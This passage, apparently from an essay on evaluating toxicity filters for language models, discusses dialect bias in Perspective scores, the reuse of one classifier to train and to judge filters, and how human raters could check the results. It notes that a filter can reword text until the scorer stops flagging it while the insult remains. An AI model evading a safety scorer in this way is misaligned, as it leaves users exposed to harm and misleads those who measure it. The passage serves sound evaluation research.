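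Automatic scores sometimes show a difference that human raters do not find. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, Perspective classified a continuation as toxic for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of those in white-aligned English. People who rated 100 continuations for each dialect found no clear difference in toxicity.

### The same classifier as teacher and judge

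LiSeCo's evaluation does not test the third premise, because Cheng and Amo Alonso used the same RoBERTa scorer, trained on Jigsaw's comments, to label the probes' training data and to score the filtered text. They disclose the reuse and explain that their guarantee concerns whichever scoring function the developer has chosen, so that function should be used to test whether the guarantee holds.

This is a fair test of the second premise. It also favours the method, so the failures are informative. Some text was still toxic by the scorer's standard. A success would reveal much less about toxicity. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, people would call ten of them toxic, and the scorer flags eight of those ten and nothing else. A filter then changes the eight until the scorer no longer flags them. The measured toxicity is zero, but the two missed answers remain. The other eight may have become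 harmless, or they may contain the same insult in words that the scorer does not flag. The true number of toxic answers could be anywhere from two to ten.

BarrierSteer and BRT-Align also reused a classifier in this way. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same loop across the whole field. Researchers used Perspective to label training data, trained classifiers and language models on those labels, and then evaluated the results with Perspective. A model that had learned Perspective's errors would score well because Perspective made the same errors when evaluating it.

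A second classifier helps only if it makes different errors from the first. In the experiment of Welbl and colleagues, the classifier that selected continuations was trained on comments that Jigsaw released, so it probably made some of the same errors as Perspective. Language models can also be biased judges. GPT-5-mini, which rated the texts in the CBF-LLM experiment, was one of the 19 models in Törnberg's study, and almost all of them had the same dialect bias. Miyaoka and Inoue themselves call for more objective evaluation.

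People can find errors that all the classifiers share, but only if they read texts that contain those errors. Welbl and colleagues deliberately showed raters many high-scoring continuations, which is a good way to find false alarms. To test the third premise, raters would have to read answers written with the filter on that score below the threshold. If they found no toxic text among 300 such answers chosen at random, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% are toxic. That figure would still depend on who the raters were and how many had to object before an answer counted as toxic.

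### The case for an operational definition

A defender of these filters can reply that any rule needs a definition people can apply. A speed limit does not capture everything people mean by dangerous driving, and drivers disagree about where it should be, but police can enforce it and it probably makes roads safer. Similarly, a filter with a fixed scorer and threshold classifies the same text the same way every time, and outsiders can test it for bias. The dialect studies were possible only because the classifiers gave definite scores.

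This reply succeeds against the objection that toxicity is too vague to regulate. A developer can choose a rule even when people disagree about hard cases, and Welbl and colleagues show that enforcing an imperfect rule can produce text that people judge less toxic.

The comparison with a speed limit does not support the third premise. Nobody infers from a driver's speed alone that the driving was safe, but accepting the premise means drawing that kind of conclusion from a score. The comparison also fails because drivers can read a speed limit and argue about it, while the boundary of a neural classifier isn't written in a form people can read. In addition, a filter searches for the nearest text or state that the classifier accepts, so it is far more likely than most drivers to exploit gaps in the rule.

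The reply therefore supports a narrower promise, such as "no answer scores above 0.5 on version 3 of this English classifier". A developer who wants to promise more can also report the share of low-scoring answers that people called toxic, and describe those people and the instructions they received.
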